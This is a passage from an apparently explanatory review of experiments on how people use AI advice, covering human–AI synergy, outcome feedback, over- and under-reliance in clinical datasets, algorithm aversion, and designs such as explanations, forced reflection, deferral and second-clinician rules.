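Berger and colleagues then used a Bayesian version of the analysis to compare synergy with and without feedback. A 95% credible interval is a range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value, if the model's assumptions hold.

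| Experiments | Outcome feedback | Effect sizes | g for synergy | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | no | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All | yes | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| With AI explanations | no | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With AI explanations | yes | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Only the interval for explanations without feedback clearly excludes zero, and in those experiments pairs did worse than their better member alone. Both intervals for experiments with feedback include zero, so these data do not establish that people achieve synergy when they get feedback.

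The evidence that the groups differ is somewhat better. Across all experiments, synergy was 0.34 higher with feedback, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.69. Where the AI explained its advice, the difference was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Berger and colleagues also report Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect of feedback with how well they fit no effect. Values above 1 favour an effect, and values below 1 favour none. The Bayes factor was 2.36 for all experiments, which is weak evidence for an effect, and 21 for those with explanations, which is strong evidence. For those without explanations it was 0.59, which is slight evidence against an effect.

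Feedback plausibly makes explanations more useful by helping people learn which ones to trust. Suppose the AI highlights the words that led it to flag a review as suspicious. A participant who learns the right answers may notice that the AI is usually right when it highlights vague praise and usually wrong when it highlights the name of a city. A participant who doesn't learn them may find the two explanations equally convincing.

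But none of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the comparison is between different experiments with different tasks. Studies that gave feedback might have found more synergy for some other reason. To check this, Berger and colleagues added to their model, one at a time, the other characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded. The effects kept the same direction in all 12 models. This is reassuring, but several characteristics together could still account for the difference.

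The most striking result has the least data behind it. According to the supplement's list of studies, all 24 effect sizes with both feedback and explanations come from four papers. Some of the counts are also unclear. The list's feedback counts add up to 68 effect sizes instead of 98. Berger and colleagues counted 172 effect sizes with explanations, while Vaccaro and colleagues counted 142.

Following the same people over time would be a better way to detect learning. Only three of the ten studies with feedback reported how people's use of the AI changed from case to case. The others averaged over the whole session, which could hide any improvement. Berger and colleagues looked at case-by-case data from three studies and found that participants learned to side with a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals to learn from. Learning to side with the AI can, by itself, bring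 a pair up to the AI's score but not above it.

Thirty cases may be too few to learn when the AI is wrong. If an AI is right 73% of the time, a participant who gets feedback on 30 cases will see it fail about eight times. Thirty cases are enough to estimate its overall accuracy to within about 16 percentage points, but hardly enough to discover which kinds of case it gets wrong.

More detailed data would help, but researchers rarely share them. In *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins (2025) reports finding open data for fewer than 10% of the papers Collins had read in the field.

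Feedback would not help equally in every setting. Berger and colleagues note that people learn best when feedback is prompt and accurate. In hiring, results come late and only for the applicants who got the job, so an experiment without feedback may be closer to real work than one that reveals the answer every time.

### Could participants have known the best answer?

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) make a more general criticism in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*. They argue that researchers can blame a poor result on participants' judgement only if the experiment gave participants enough information for a perfectly rational person to work out the best decision.

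The best decision may still turn out badly. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a high chance of rain has decided sensibly, even if the day stays dry. An experimenter who marks this as a mistake is judging the person by an outcome nobody could have known.

Hullman and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary experiment in which people decide whether to book flights. An AI predicts whether each flight will be delayed. Participants learn that the AI is 80% accurate, but not how common delays are. To see why this matters, suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI correctly identifies 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones.

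| Per 100 flights | Half are delayed | One in ten is delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed flights that the AI flags | 40 of 50 | 8 of 10 |
| Punctual flights that the AI flags | 10 of 50 | 18 of 90 |
| Chance that a flagged flight is delayed | 80% | 31% |

The AI is equally accurate in both columns. A participant who knows nothing else about the flight should believe its warning in the first case and doubt it in the second. If the experimenter doesn't tell her which case applies, she has to guess.

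Participants also need to know how the experimenter will score their choices. One scoring rule that Hullman and colleagues use gives $0.50 for booking a punctual flight and $0.80 for declining a delayed one. It takes away $1 for booking a delayed flight and $0.50 for declining a punctual one. If q is the probability of a delay, the expected scores are

booking: 0.5(1 − q) − q = 0.5 − 1.5q

declining: 0.8q − 0.5(1 − q) = 1.3q − 0.5

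Booking is better only if q, the chance of delay, is below about 36%. Under a rule that treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, it is better whenever q is below 50%. A flight with a 40% chance of delay is worth booking only under the second rule. If participants don't know the rule, two people who disagree may both be reasoning correctly but assuming different rules.

To see how common such gaps are, Hullman and colleagues examined 46 of the studies that Lai and colleagues had surveyed. They could judge the quality of people's decisions in 39 of them, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in those decisions, such as over-reliance. Only 7 gave participants enough information in every condition, and 3 more did so in some conditions. Another 25 gave too little information, and the other 4 papers were too vague to tell. In 25 of the 39, the researchers also judged answers by a different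 rule from the one they used to reward participants.

These counts involve some judgement. Two authors divided the studies between them and discussed the difficult ones, so there is no measure of how often they would have agreed independently. The studies date from 2018 to 2021, and Vaccaro and colleagues pooled only some of them. Even so, one could ignore the problem only if it were far less common in other studies.

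The criticism applies directly to over-reliance, which researchers usually identify by checking whether the advice someone followed was wrong. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, a person alone is right 60% of the time, and nothing in the experiment helps her tell its good advice from its bad. Her best policy is to follow it every time, which means following wrong advice in one case out of five. A researcher could record each of these cases as over-reliance. That label would be correct in that she relied on wrong advice, but it isn't evidence that she decided badly.

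People in real jobs rarely know the exact odds or how to score each outcome. Hullman and colleagues argue that experiments should still meet the standard because people in real jobs have their own goals and knowledge, which an experiment does not automatically reproduce. Someone booking a real flight, for example, knows how bad a delay would be for her. An experiment that relies on what participants already believe about flights partly tests whether their beliefs match the researchers' dataset. One solution is to record each person's own prediction first and then treat the task as a choice between that prediction and the AI's. Berger and colleagues found that participants made an independent first decision in only 114 of the 370 effect sizes. In most of the others, participants saw the AI's output while they were deciding, so there is no first judgement from which to derive a reliance pattern.

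Outcome feedback can supply some of the missing information by letting participants gradually learn how common delays are and how often the AI is right. Hullman and colleagues warn that this learning takes many cases. Feedback also changes the best decision during the experiment, because a rational person would treat the last flight differently from the first.

### What the averages still support

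Neither criticism refutes the finding that people do better with AI than alone. Hullman and colleagues accept that a well-designed randomised experiment can show that an AI improved accuracy, even if participants lacked some of what they needed to decide well. The improvement may be smaller than 0.64 because of publication bias.

The shortfall against the better member also still describes what happened under the conditions researchers chose. An employer who gives staff an AI system with a brief introduction and no feedback would be creating similar conditions. If the AI is better than the staff at that task, these experiments give little reason to expect synergy. But the shortfall is not good evidence that people are biased or that they could not do better with more information and practice.

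The contrast between tasks where people are better and tasks where the AI is better remains one of the clearest patterns in the data. But it is a correlation, since nobody randomly assigned experiments a strong or a weak AI.

The case against explanations is weaker. Because explanations made no difference on average, Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might give them less attention. If Berger and colleagues are right, that average combines a benefit for people who get feedback with a loss for people who don't. Four papers are too few to establish this, but an experiment that varied both explanations and feedback could test it.

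All 370 effect sizes come from laboratory or online experiments, and all the papers appeared before July 2023, so they predate current AI models. It is hard to say whether newer models would raise or lower the average. A stronger AI will outperform people alone on more tasks, and when the AI is better than people, human–AI pairs have tended to do worse than the AI alone. But average synergy rose between 2020 and 2023, while AI was improving quickly.

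## Do people follow AI advice too much or too little?

In the pooled experiments, people working with an AI more accurate than they were usually did worse than the AI would have done alone. Over-reliance and under-reliance can both cause this, and researchers have mostly studied them separately. Some study automation bias, in which people follow a computer even when it is wrong. Others study algorithm aversion, in which people refuse to use an algorithm that would do better than they do. The same people can make both mistakes.

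### Following wrong advice

One comparison in the knee MRI experiment bears on automation bias. Each radiologist diagnosed 120 of the 240 scans before seeing the AI's reading (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023, *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*). The reading then appeared alone for half of those 120 scans and with a heat map for the other half. The heat map marked the parts of the scan that supposedly most influenced the AI's reading.

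| What the radiologists had | Less experienced (4 people) | More experienced (8 people) |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 77% right | 81% right |
| The AI's reading | 84% | 85% |
| The AI's reading and a heat map | 73% | 80% |

With the heat map, the radiologists were significantly more likely to abandon a correct diagnosis and follow wrong advice. The less experienced group was less accurate than it had been unaided. With only 12 people, the differences in accuracy between these conditions could be due to chance, so the evidence for the change in behaviour is stronger than the evidence for the loss of accuracy.

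Anyone who takes advice will sometimes take bad advice. Counting the times people followed bad AI advice shows that automation bias exists, but to conclude that they should have listened less, researchers also need to know how much good advice the same people accepted.

### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err

In the first of five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), 361 participants played the part of a business school's admissions officer and predicted how real past students had ranked among their classmates, using facts such as test scores and interview quality. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts.

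The researchers varied what people saw beforehand. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the right answers. Another saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the right answers, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten new students.

The model's forecasts were more accurate than people's own. Among people who saw both sets of practice forecasts, their own missed by 27 percentiles on average and the model's by 23. On the ten paid forecasts, the model would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. But people who had watched the model work were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Across the five studies, 610 of the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet even they were among the least likely to choose it.

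The same thing happened when people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, a task on which their error was nearly twice the model's. Participants with no experience of the task expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed only 6. Some disappointment was therefore reasonable, but how people responded to it is harder to defend. Seeing the model's mistakes reliably lowered their confidence in the model, while seeing a human forecaster's larger mistakes mostly left their confidence in the human unchanged. Most people who were equally confident in both bet on the human.

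Feedback made participants less likely to choose the model, even though it was the better forecaster, which casts some doubt on the hope that seeing outcomes will teach people when to trust an AI. However, participants had to use either only their own forecasts or only the model's, so they could not apply what they had learned by taking the model's advice on some students and ignoring it on others. The experiments are therefore good evidence about which forecaster people prefer after seeing errors, but weaker evidence about how they treat a particular piece of advice.

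### Preferring an algorithm to other people

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Half were told that an algorithm had produced it and half that it was the average guess of earlier participants. (Both were true, because the algorithm simply took the average.)

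The table gives the weight of advice, the share of the distance towards the advice that people moved.

| What people estimated | Advice labelled as an algorithm's | The same advice labelled as other people's |
|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| A song's place in the charts | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How attractive someone would find a date | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The researchers also asked 119 academics, recruited mainly through a society for the study of judgement, to predict the result for the dating task. On average, the academics expected people to give the algorithm's advice less weight than advice from other people.

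The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies who had not seen the model perform were also generally willing to use it. Logg and colleagues also compared the algorithm with other people, whereas most of the aversion studies compared it with the participant. When they repeated the airline task without feedback, 88% of participants preferred the algorithm's estimate to another participant's, but only 66% preferred it to their own.

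People can therefore like algorithms and still use them too little. In a further experiment with 671 participants, some received a guess from one randomly chosen person and others received an algorithm's average of 314 guesses. To be as accurate as possible, participants should have given the one person's guess about as much weight as their own (0.5) and relied almost entirely on the average (a weight near 1). They gave the algorithm more weight than the person, 0.34 compared with 0.24, but 0.34 was much further below the appropriate weight.

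Experts followed advice even less. Logg and colleagues gave the same questions to 70 people who worked in American national security and 301 members of the public. The public gave more weight to the algorithm, as before. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when both groups had the algorithm's advice. The accuracy comparison is weak evidence because it rests on three forecasts, and the advice was badly wrong on one of them (it gave a 12% chance to an event that then happened). The study is better evidence that expertise makes people hold on to their own view.

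Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how professional radiologists weigh an AI's predictions about chest X-rays. They varied whether the radiologists saw the predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The history improved the radiologists' assessments, but on average the predictions did not, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The predictions improved assessments when the AI was confident and worsened them when it was unsure. Compared with an ideal reasoner, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence when both came from the same image, so the AI could still mislead them on a particular X-ray. Amin and colleagues model this second mistake, known as correlation neglect.

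### Both mistakes in seven clinical datasets

Campagner and colleagues reanalysed seven datasets in which clinicians gave one diagnosis before seeing the AI's and a final one afterwards, so it is possible to compare following AI advice too much with following it too little. The clinician–AI pairs achieved synergy in three of the seven datasets.

Campagner and colleagues published the number of decisions with each reliance pattern. The error rates below, calculated from those counts, and the interpretation that follows are new to this report. The first rate is how often clinicians who were initially wrong rejected correct advice. The second is how often clinicians who were initially right followed wrong advice. The last column compares the accuracy of the final decisions with that of the clinicians alone or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate.

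| Dataset | AI system | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice followed | Lead over the better member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | simulated | 238 of 284 (84%) | 21 of 223 (9%) | −3.0 points |
| Heart traces (ECG) | simulated | 102 of 173 (59%) | 12 of 83 (14%) | −3.6 points |
| Bleeding in the gut | simulated | 649 of 1,025 (63%) | 75 of 485 (15%) | −5.6 points |
| Small-bowel inflammation | simulated | 350 of 534 (66%) | 61 of 397 (15%) | −0.5 points |
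| Spinal X-rays | real | 9 of 47 (19%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | +9.4 points |
| Ulcerative colitis | simulated | 345 of 519 (66%) | 141 of 635 (22%) | +1.6 points |
| Colorectal lesions | real | 251 of 1,078 (23%) | 540 of 1,494 (36%) | +3.4 points |

In all four failures, clinicians rejected most of the correct advice that could have fixed their mistakes and followed only a small part of the wrong advice that could have misled them. Under-reliance led to six to eleven times as many wrong decisions as over-reliance.

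If over-reliance were removed completely, so that no clinician gave up a right answer for wrong advice, most of these groups would still trail the AI. The knee radiologists made 46 fewer correct diagnoses than the AI and lost 21 by following it, so they would still be 25 behind. The ECG readers would still be 18 behind, and the clinicians looking for bleeding would be 213 behind. Only the clinicians looking for small-bowel inflammation would have overtaken the AI, because they were 21 behind and had lost 61 correct decisions this way.

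If the clinicians had instead accepted more of the correct advice and no more of the wrong advice, the knee radiologists would have needed to accept 47 of the 238 correct readings they rejected, about a fifth. The ECG readers would have needed to accept 31 of 102, those looking for bleeding 289 of 649, and those looking for inflammation 22 of 350.

Trusting all of the AI's advice more means accepting more of its wrong advice too, and can at best match the AI's score, as in the example with 100 scans. To beat that score, the knee radiologists would also have needed to tell the AI's good advice from its bad. They accepted 16% of the right advice and 9% of the wrong, which is a small difference.

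### The "dominance trap"

Campagner and colleagues explain the four failures differently. In each case, the AI alone was more accurate than the clinicians alone, and the clinicians failed to correct it. They call this a dominance trap, in which a strong AI prevents synergy by "eroding human corrective intervention". In their discussion, they warn that people who rely too much on an AI have fewer chances to correct it, and they recommend ways of working that keep human judgement active.

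In the four failures, the clinicians kept between 85% and 91% of their right answers when the AI gave wrong advice. If a strong AI had made them less willing to correct it, one would expect them to have given up many of those answers.

The confusion comes partly from the name "human correction", since the condition can fail when people overrule the AI either too often or too rarely. Campagner and colleagues allow for this when they describe the condition as spotting real exceptions more often than "fabricating exceptions". In these datasets, the clinicians found most of the real exceptions but also identified a great many false ones.

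A weaker version of the trap follows from arithmetic, even if no one becomes less vigilant. When the AI is much better than the person, there are more cases in which only the AI is right, so the person has to be more selective about overruling it. The clinicians looking for bleeding faced 1,025 cases in which only the AI was right and 485 in which only they were. Even if they had kept all 485 of their own right answers, rejecting the AI's right advice 649 times would have made them less accurate than the AI alone.

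Comparing the datasets doesn't support the stronger version of the claim either. The AI's advantage was largest for ECGs and bleeding, at 10 or 11 percentage points, and clinicians followed about 15% of the wrong advice on those tasks. They followed the largest share of wrong advice, 36%, for colorectal lesions, where the AI was 4 points less accurate than they were. However, the seven datasets differ in task, clinicians and software, so this comparison can't establish cause. A proper test would give the same clinicians a weak AI for some cases and a strong one for others, then check whether they corrected a smaller share of the strong one's mistakes.

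In 2023, Cabitza and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the later paper, concluded that the knee radiologists relied too little on the AI, with or without heat maps.

### Judging first may make people stubborn

Every clinician in the table had committed to a diagnosis before the advice appeared. In 2023, Cabitza and colleagues suggested, as one explanation for their results, that people may look for reasons to keep an answer they have already written down. The ECG study gives this some support. The researchers randomly assigned readers either to judge first or to see the AI's diagnosis along with the ECG. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues later reported in *Five Degrees of Separation* that those who judged first were right 66% of the time, compared with 82% for those who saw the advice at once.

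Researchers need a first judgement to calculate these rates, but recording it may make people reject more advice. The rates in the table therefore describe clinicians who record a judgement before seeing the AI's answer, and they may well overstate under-reliance among clinicians who see the answer straight away.

### How far to trust the counts

In five of the seven datasets the AI was simulated, meaning the researchers supplied answers with a chosen level of accuracy. Its mistakes may therefore not fall on the cases a real system would get wrong. If they fall on easy scans, clinicians will catch them and over-reliance will look rarer than it would be in a hospital. In the ECG study, the researchers also made the advice on the first five cases correct so that an early mistake would not discourage readers from using the AI, an effect Dietvorst and colleagues had found. Both datasets with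 a real AI show synergy, and four of the five with a simulated AI do not. But in both datasets with a real AI, the clinicians alone were slightly better than the AI, which itself makes synergy more likely.

Three of the totals are also larger than the number of readers times the number of cases that Campagner and colleagues give.

| Dataset | Readers × cases | Decisions counted | Probable reason |
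|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 12 × 120 = 1,440 | 1,548 | unclear |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 21 × 20 = 420 | 840 | two revisions of each diagnosis |
| Spinal X-rays | 7 × 12 = 84 | 288 | 16 readers and 18 images |

The X-ray total fits *Five Degrees of Separation*, where Cabitza and colleagues list 16 orthopaedists and 18 images, so the group was probably larger than the seven people Campagner and colleagues mention. The ECG readers could change their diagnosis once after seeing the AI's answer and again after reading an explanation, which would double the count exactly. If that is the reason, the same first judgement appears twice, and the 840 decisions carry less information than 840 separate ones would. (The three large endoscopy datasets have the opposite discrepancy, because many participants stopped before the end.)

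The knee MRI total is harder to explain. *Five Degrees of Separation* reports 14 radiologists instead of 12, but 14 people judging 120 scans would make 1,680 decisions. The accuracy figures also differ. The 2023 averages for radiologists who judged first, with and without heat maps, combine to about 81%, just above the AI's 80%, while both later papers report 77%. It is therefore less certain than the table suggests whether this group narrowly missed or narrowly reached synergy. A discrepancy of this size is far too small to reverse the gap between the two error rates, 84% and 9%.

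### Why one measure cannot settle the question

Over-reliance, measured as the share of wrong advice people follow, does not by itself show how well they perform with AI. Of the seven groups, the knee radiologists followed the least wrong advice (9%), but they performed worse than the AI. The endoscopists who judged colorectal lesions followed the most (36%), yet they outperformed both the AI and their own unaided judgement. They followed more bad advice because they followed more advice of every kind, and they gained more from the good advice than they lost from the bad.

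Measuring how often people end up agreeing with the AI works no better:

| Dataset | Final decisions that agreed with the AI | Synergy |
|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 71% | no |
| Spinal X-rays | 72% | yes |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 84% | no |
| Colorectal lesions | 85% | yes |

Agreement includes cases in which the person and the AI had the same answer from the start, and it doesn't distinguish good corrections from bad ones. The weight of advice similarly doesn't distinguish good advice from bad. Logg and colleagues could treat a higher weight as an improvement in the photograph task because they knew that the advice was off by only a pound. Someone who gave full weight to the 12% forecast would have scored very high on the same measure even though their answer was badly wrong.

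Synergy depends not only on the two error rates but also on how often the clinicians and the AI are each right when they disagree. Clinicians rejected 66% of the right advice about small-bowel inflammation and the same share about ulcerative colitis. They followed more of the wrong advice about colitis (22% against 15%), yet only the colitis group achieved synergy. When clinicians and the AI disagreed about colitis, the clinicians were right in 635 cases and the AI in 519, so the clinicians' habit of keeping their own answer usually helped. For inflammation, the clinicians were right in 397 cases and the AI in 534, so the same habit kept the group from achieving synergy.

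## Can explanations or a different order of work improve reliance?

Designers have tried changing what people see with the AI's advice, when they see it, and whether they see it at all, because telling everyone to trust the AI more would help some groups and hurt others. These changes can produce synergy only if they help people tell right advice from wrong.

### Explanations

An explanation gives reasons for the AI's advice, such as the words in a review that most influenced it. The reasons are meant to convince people when the advice is right and help them notice something odd when it is wrong.

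Early experiments seemed to show that explanations improve reliance, since people did better with explained advice than alone. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in those experiments was usually much more accurate than the people, and would have done better by itself than they did with its advice. People could have raised their scores simply by agreeing with the AI more often.

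Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. In one, participants decided whether each of 50 beer reviews was positive or negative, and learned after each one whether they had been right. About 100 people worked under each condition. People working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI was right on 84% of the reviews. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, which is synergy. People who also saw the influential words highlighted reached 88%. On book reviews and on logic questions from a law school admission test, people working with the AI also did better than either people or the AI alone. Explanations added no significant improvement on these tasks either, and explanations written by a person did no better.

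The highlights did change behaviour. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer were more accurate when the AI was right (less under-reliance) and less accurate when it was wrong (more over-reliance). The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews, so a loss of about five percentage points on the other eight cancels a gain of one point on those 42. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most of the AI's mistakes there were on reviews that people found easy.

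Berger and colleagues found signs that explanations help when people get outcome feedback. These participants had feedback and achieved synergy, but they achieved it just as well without explanations.

Later results are mixed. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) found that heat maps improved people's performance in factory and medical inspection. A heat map may help most when it points to a spot the inspector can check by eye. But heat maps made the knee radiologists more likely to abandon a correct diagnosis. Campagner and colleagues (2026) recommended using explanations to convey how reliable a particular piece of advice is, or to present an alternative answer. Bansal and colleagues had already tried presenting an alternative by highlighting the evidence for both answers, but accuracy did not improve significantly.

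### Making people think before they accept

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people rarely work through an AI's explanations and instead follow or ignore the AI based on a general impression of its competence. A "cognitive forcing function" is a step that interrupts this habit, as a checklist does in an operating theatre.

The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to do one of three things first: click a button, give their own answer or wait 30 seconds. These three obstacles produced similar results, so the table combines them.

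| Right ingredient chosen | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals where the AI was right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The obstacles reduced over-reliance. Participants accepted 48% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 64% when the advice appeared immediately. On the meals where the AI was wrong, they still did far worse than people who had no AI.

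The last row can be calculated from the other two because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals. It suggests that people also used correct advice slightly less, which would explain why the overall score barely changed. Buçinca and colleagues did not test this difference, and it may be due to chance.

Both groups did better than people working alone, but neither came near synergy, since anyone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 75%. The whole shortfall came from meals on which the AI was right but people didn't use its advice. Although the experiment was designed to reduce over-reliance, this failure to use good advice lowered scores more than over-reliance did.

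The effect also depends on the measure. When Buçinca and colleagues counted an answer as right only if the replacement was also the best one, they found a drop in over-reliance from 30% to 26%, which could easily be due to chance.

According to the paper's summary, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. But of the four ratings, only complexity differed significantly between forced reflection and immediate advice (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). Trust and willingness to use the system were not significantly lower with forced reflection. Another possible drawback is that the designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. The evidence for this comes mainly from the stricter measure. When only the choice of ingredient was counted, both groups improved substantially on the meals where the AI was wrong.

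Leaving the explanation unfinished is a milder way to force reflection. De Jong, Paananen and Tag (2025) tested partial explanations in two experiments, one on finding the shortest path through a network and one on correcting spelling and grammar. People followed fewer incorrect suggestions, though their performance varied with the difficulty of the task and how much they enjoyed effortful thinking.

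### Judging before or after seeing the advice

Having people answer before they see the AI's answer, one of the obstacles in the meal experiment, is meant to stop them from starting with the AI's answer and looking for reasons to agree. It may also have made the clinicians in the seven datasets stick to their own answers. Cabitza and colleagues compared answering first with seeing the AI's answer first in two studies. In the knee MRI study, radiologists read half the scans each way, while the ECG study used a different group for each order.

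| | People alone | AI alone | Judge first, then see advice | See advice immediately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 84% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 54% | 70% | 66% | 82% |

In both studies, people who saw the advice immediately achieved synergy and people who judged first did not. The gap in the MRI study may be smaller, because the team reports conflicting figures for the people who judged first.

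The ECG gap looks much larger, but the group that saw the AI's advice immediately may simply have contained more skilled readers, which can happen by chance when 44 people are divided in two. That group scored 82%, or 16.4 of the 20 traces. The AI was right on 14, so these readers must have been right on at least 2.4 of the 6 traces where it was wrong, which is 40%. According to the counts that Campagner and colleagues published, readers in the other group were right on only 33% of those 6 traces before they had seen any advice, and wrong advice is unlikely to make people more accurate than they would be unaided.

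The results are consistent with judging first increasing under-reliance, but they do not isolate that effect, because a first judgement was recorded in only one of the two orders. Buçinca and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people made better decisions when the advice came second. The best order may depend on whether over-reliance or under-reliance is more common in the task.

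Judging each case before seeing the AI's advice takes longer because clinicians must decide twice, but it keeps them practising unaided diagnosis. Cabitza and colleagues rate the risk of losing skills as higher when the advice comes first, though this is their qualitative assessment and they did not measure it.

### Telling people where the AI fails

A person who knows what kinds of case the AI gets wrong can overrule it on those and accept its advice on the rest. In the earlier example of 100 scans, the doctor and the AI are both right on 70, only the doctor is right on 10, and only the AI is right on 15. Suppose she learns that the AI is unreliable on knees that have had surgery, and overrules it only on those. If such knees make up 8 of the 10 scans that only she gets right and 3 of the 15 that only the AI gets right, she scores 70 + 8 + 12 = 90, five more than the AI alone. If they make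 up 9 of those 15 instead of 3, she scores 84, one fewer than the AI alone, so a warning that is true but too broad can do harm.

*Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) tested instructions of this sort in two experiments, the second more demanding than the first. The task required an operator to keep responding as the situation changed. Explaining a specific weakness of the system improved the joint performance of people and AI. This improvement could reflect less over-reliance, less under-reliance or both. Outperforming people who lack the explanation is a lower standard than synergy. The method also requires that someone has already found the weakness.

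Confidence scores give similar information about each case. In the beer experiment, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were in the half of the reviews on which it was less confident, which may be why explanations added so little. But in the meal experiment, telling people when the AI was unsure made no significant difference compared with a plain explanation.

### Giving advice on only some cases

A system can also use its confidence to decide which cases to leave to the person, an arrangement called deferral. With deferral, the AI would label the 25 beer reviews on which it was more confident and get 24 right. A person would label the other 25 without advice. The AI would have got 18 of those right, so handing them over improves accuracy only if the person gets at least 19. At people's average accuracy of 82%, the person would get 20 or 21, and the pair would reach about 89%, the same as the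 pairs who saw all the advice. But the person might well do worse than average if the reviews that are difficult for the AI are also difficult for people.

More elaborate systems learn from past decisions which cases to hand over. Campagner and colleagues cite a proof that achieving synergy through deferral is, in general, computationally infeasible. Deferral avoids reliance errors but doesn't correct them, because either the human or the AI decides each case alone.

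A system that abstains gives no advice on some cases, but the person still makes every decision. Abstaining removes wrong advice, along with any right advice on the same cases. It might also change how people treat the advice they do get. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes an experiment designed to isolate this second effect. Participants do eight tasks, and the AI either advises on all of them or abstains on two. Its advice is always correct, so any change in how readily people accept it cannot come from better advice. But with no wrong advice to follow, the experiment can detect only a change in under-reliance, and no human–AI pair can outperform the AI alone.

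Another option is for the AI to offer a set of answers. In conformal prediction, developers use past cases to make the set large enough to contain the right answer with a chosen frequency, such as 95%. A doctor who sees three possible diagnoses can't simply copy the AI, but if she has to choose from the set, she will be wrong whenever it omits the right one. For a yes-or-no question, a set that contains both answers amounts to abstaining.

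Cabitza and colleagues examined a rule that hands disputed cases to a second person. They call it displacement, because nobody sees the AI's advice:

1. One clinician makes a diagnosis.
2. If the AI's diagnosis is the same, it becomes final.
3. If they differ, a second clinician, who has seen neither answer, makes a diagnosis, and that becomes final.

The result is always the majority view of the two clinicians and the AI. The clinicians overrule the AI only when both disagree with it. If P is a clinician's accuracy, A is the AI's and all errors are independent, the rule's lead over the AI is

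P²(1 − A) − (1 − P)²A

The first term is how often both clinicians are right and the AI is wrong, and the second is how often both are wrong and the AI is right. This is human correction again, but by two people. For the knee scans, it is 0.116 − 0.046, or about 7 percentage points.

| | AI alone | Second-clinician rule, if errors are independent | Second-clinician rule, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
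| Knee MRI | 80% | 87% | 87% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 70% | 64% | 63% |
| Spinal X-rays | 78% | 88% | 89% |
| Endoscopy | 82% | 88% | 85% |

The rule outperformed the AI in three of the four settings. It failed on the ECGs because readers working alone were right only 54% of the time, so agreement between two of them was weak evidence that the more accurate AI was wrong. In endoscopy, the rule gained less than the formula predicts, probably because clinicians tend to make mistakes on the same videos.

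The researchers simulated the rule by drawing at random from first judgements that clinicians had already recorded. No clinician in these studies worked under the rule, and one who did would know that a request for a second diagnosis meant the first had been disputed. Two people can also beat the AI more easily than one person can. The extra work is moderate, since radiologists and the AI disagreed on 32% of the knee scans, so 100 scans would take about 132 readings.

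### Pointing out what the person has missed

Most explanations justify the advice. In *COMPLLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) instead trained a language model to point out evidence that an existing recommendation does not account for. For example, if a vision model has estimated a patient's risk of heart trouble from an X-ray, the language model might pick out fluid around the lungs from the written report.

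The training started from past cases with known answers. A language model listed the findings, or signals, in the texts, and a statistical model estimated how much each one improved the best possible decision once the recommendation was known. The researchers then trained the language model further, rewarding it for naming signals that were in the text and added information to the recommendation. It also received the full reward for naming no signals when none would help.

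They tested the result on 232 people, who judged whether the last reply in a conversation with a chatbot was toxic. The right answer was the majority view of a large group of annotators. Every participant saw a recommendation that came from one demographic group of those annotators, not from an AI. Each person judged seven conversations under each of four conditions.

| What people saw besides the recommendation | Correct |
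|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.8% |
| Signals chosen without regard to the recommendation | 48.0% |
| A trained model's own prediction | 48.2% |
| ComplLLM's signals | 60.9% |

The 11-point gain is too large to be due to chance, though some people benefited much more than others. The trained model's prediction did not help, even though it was the most informative aid.

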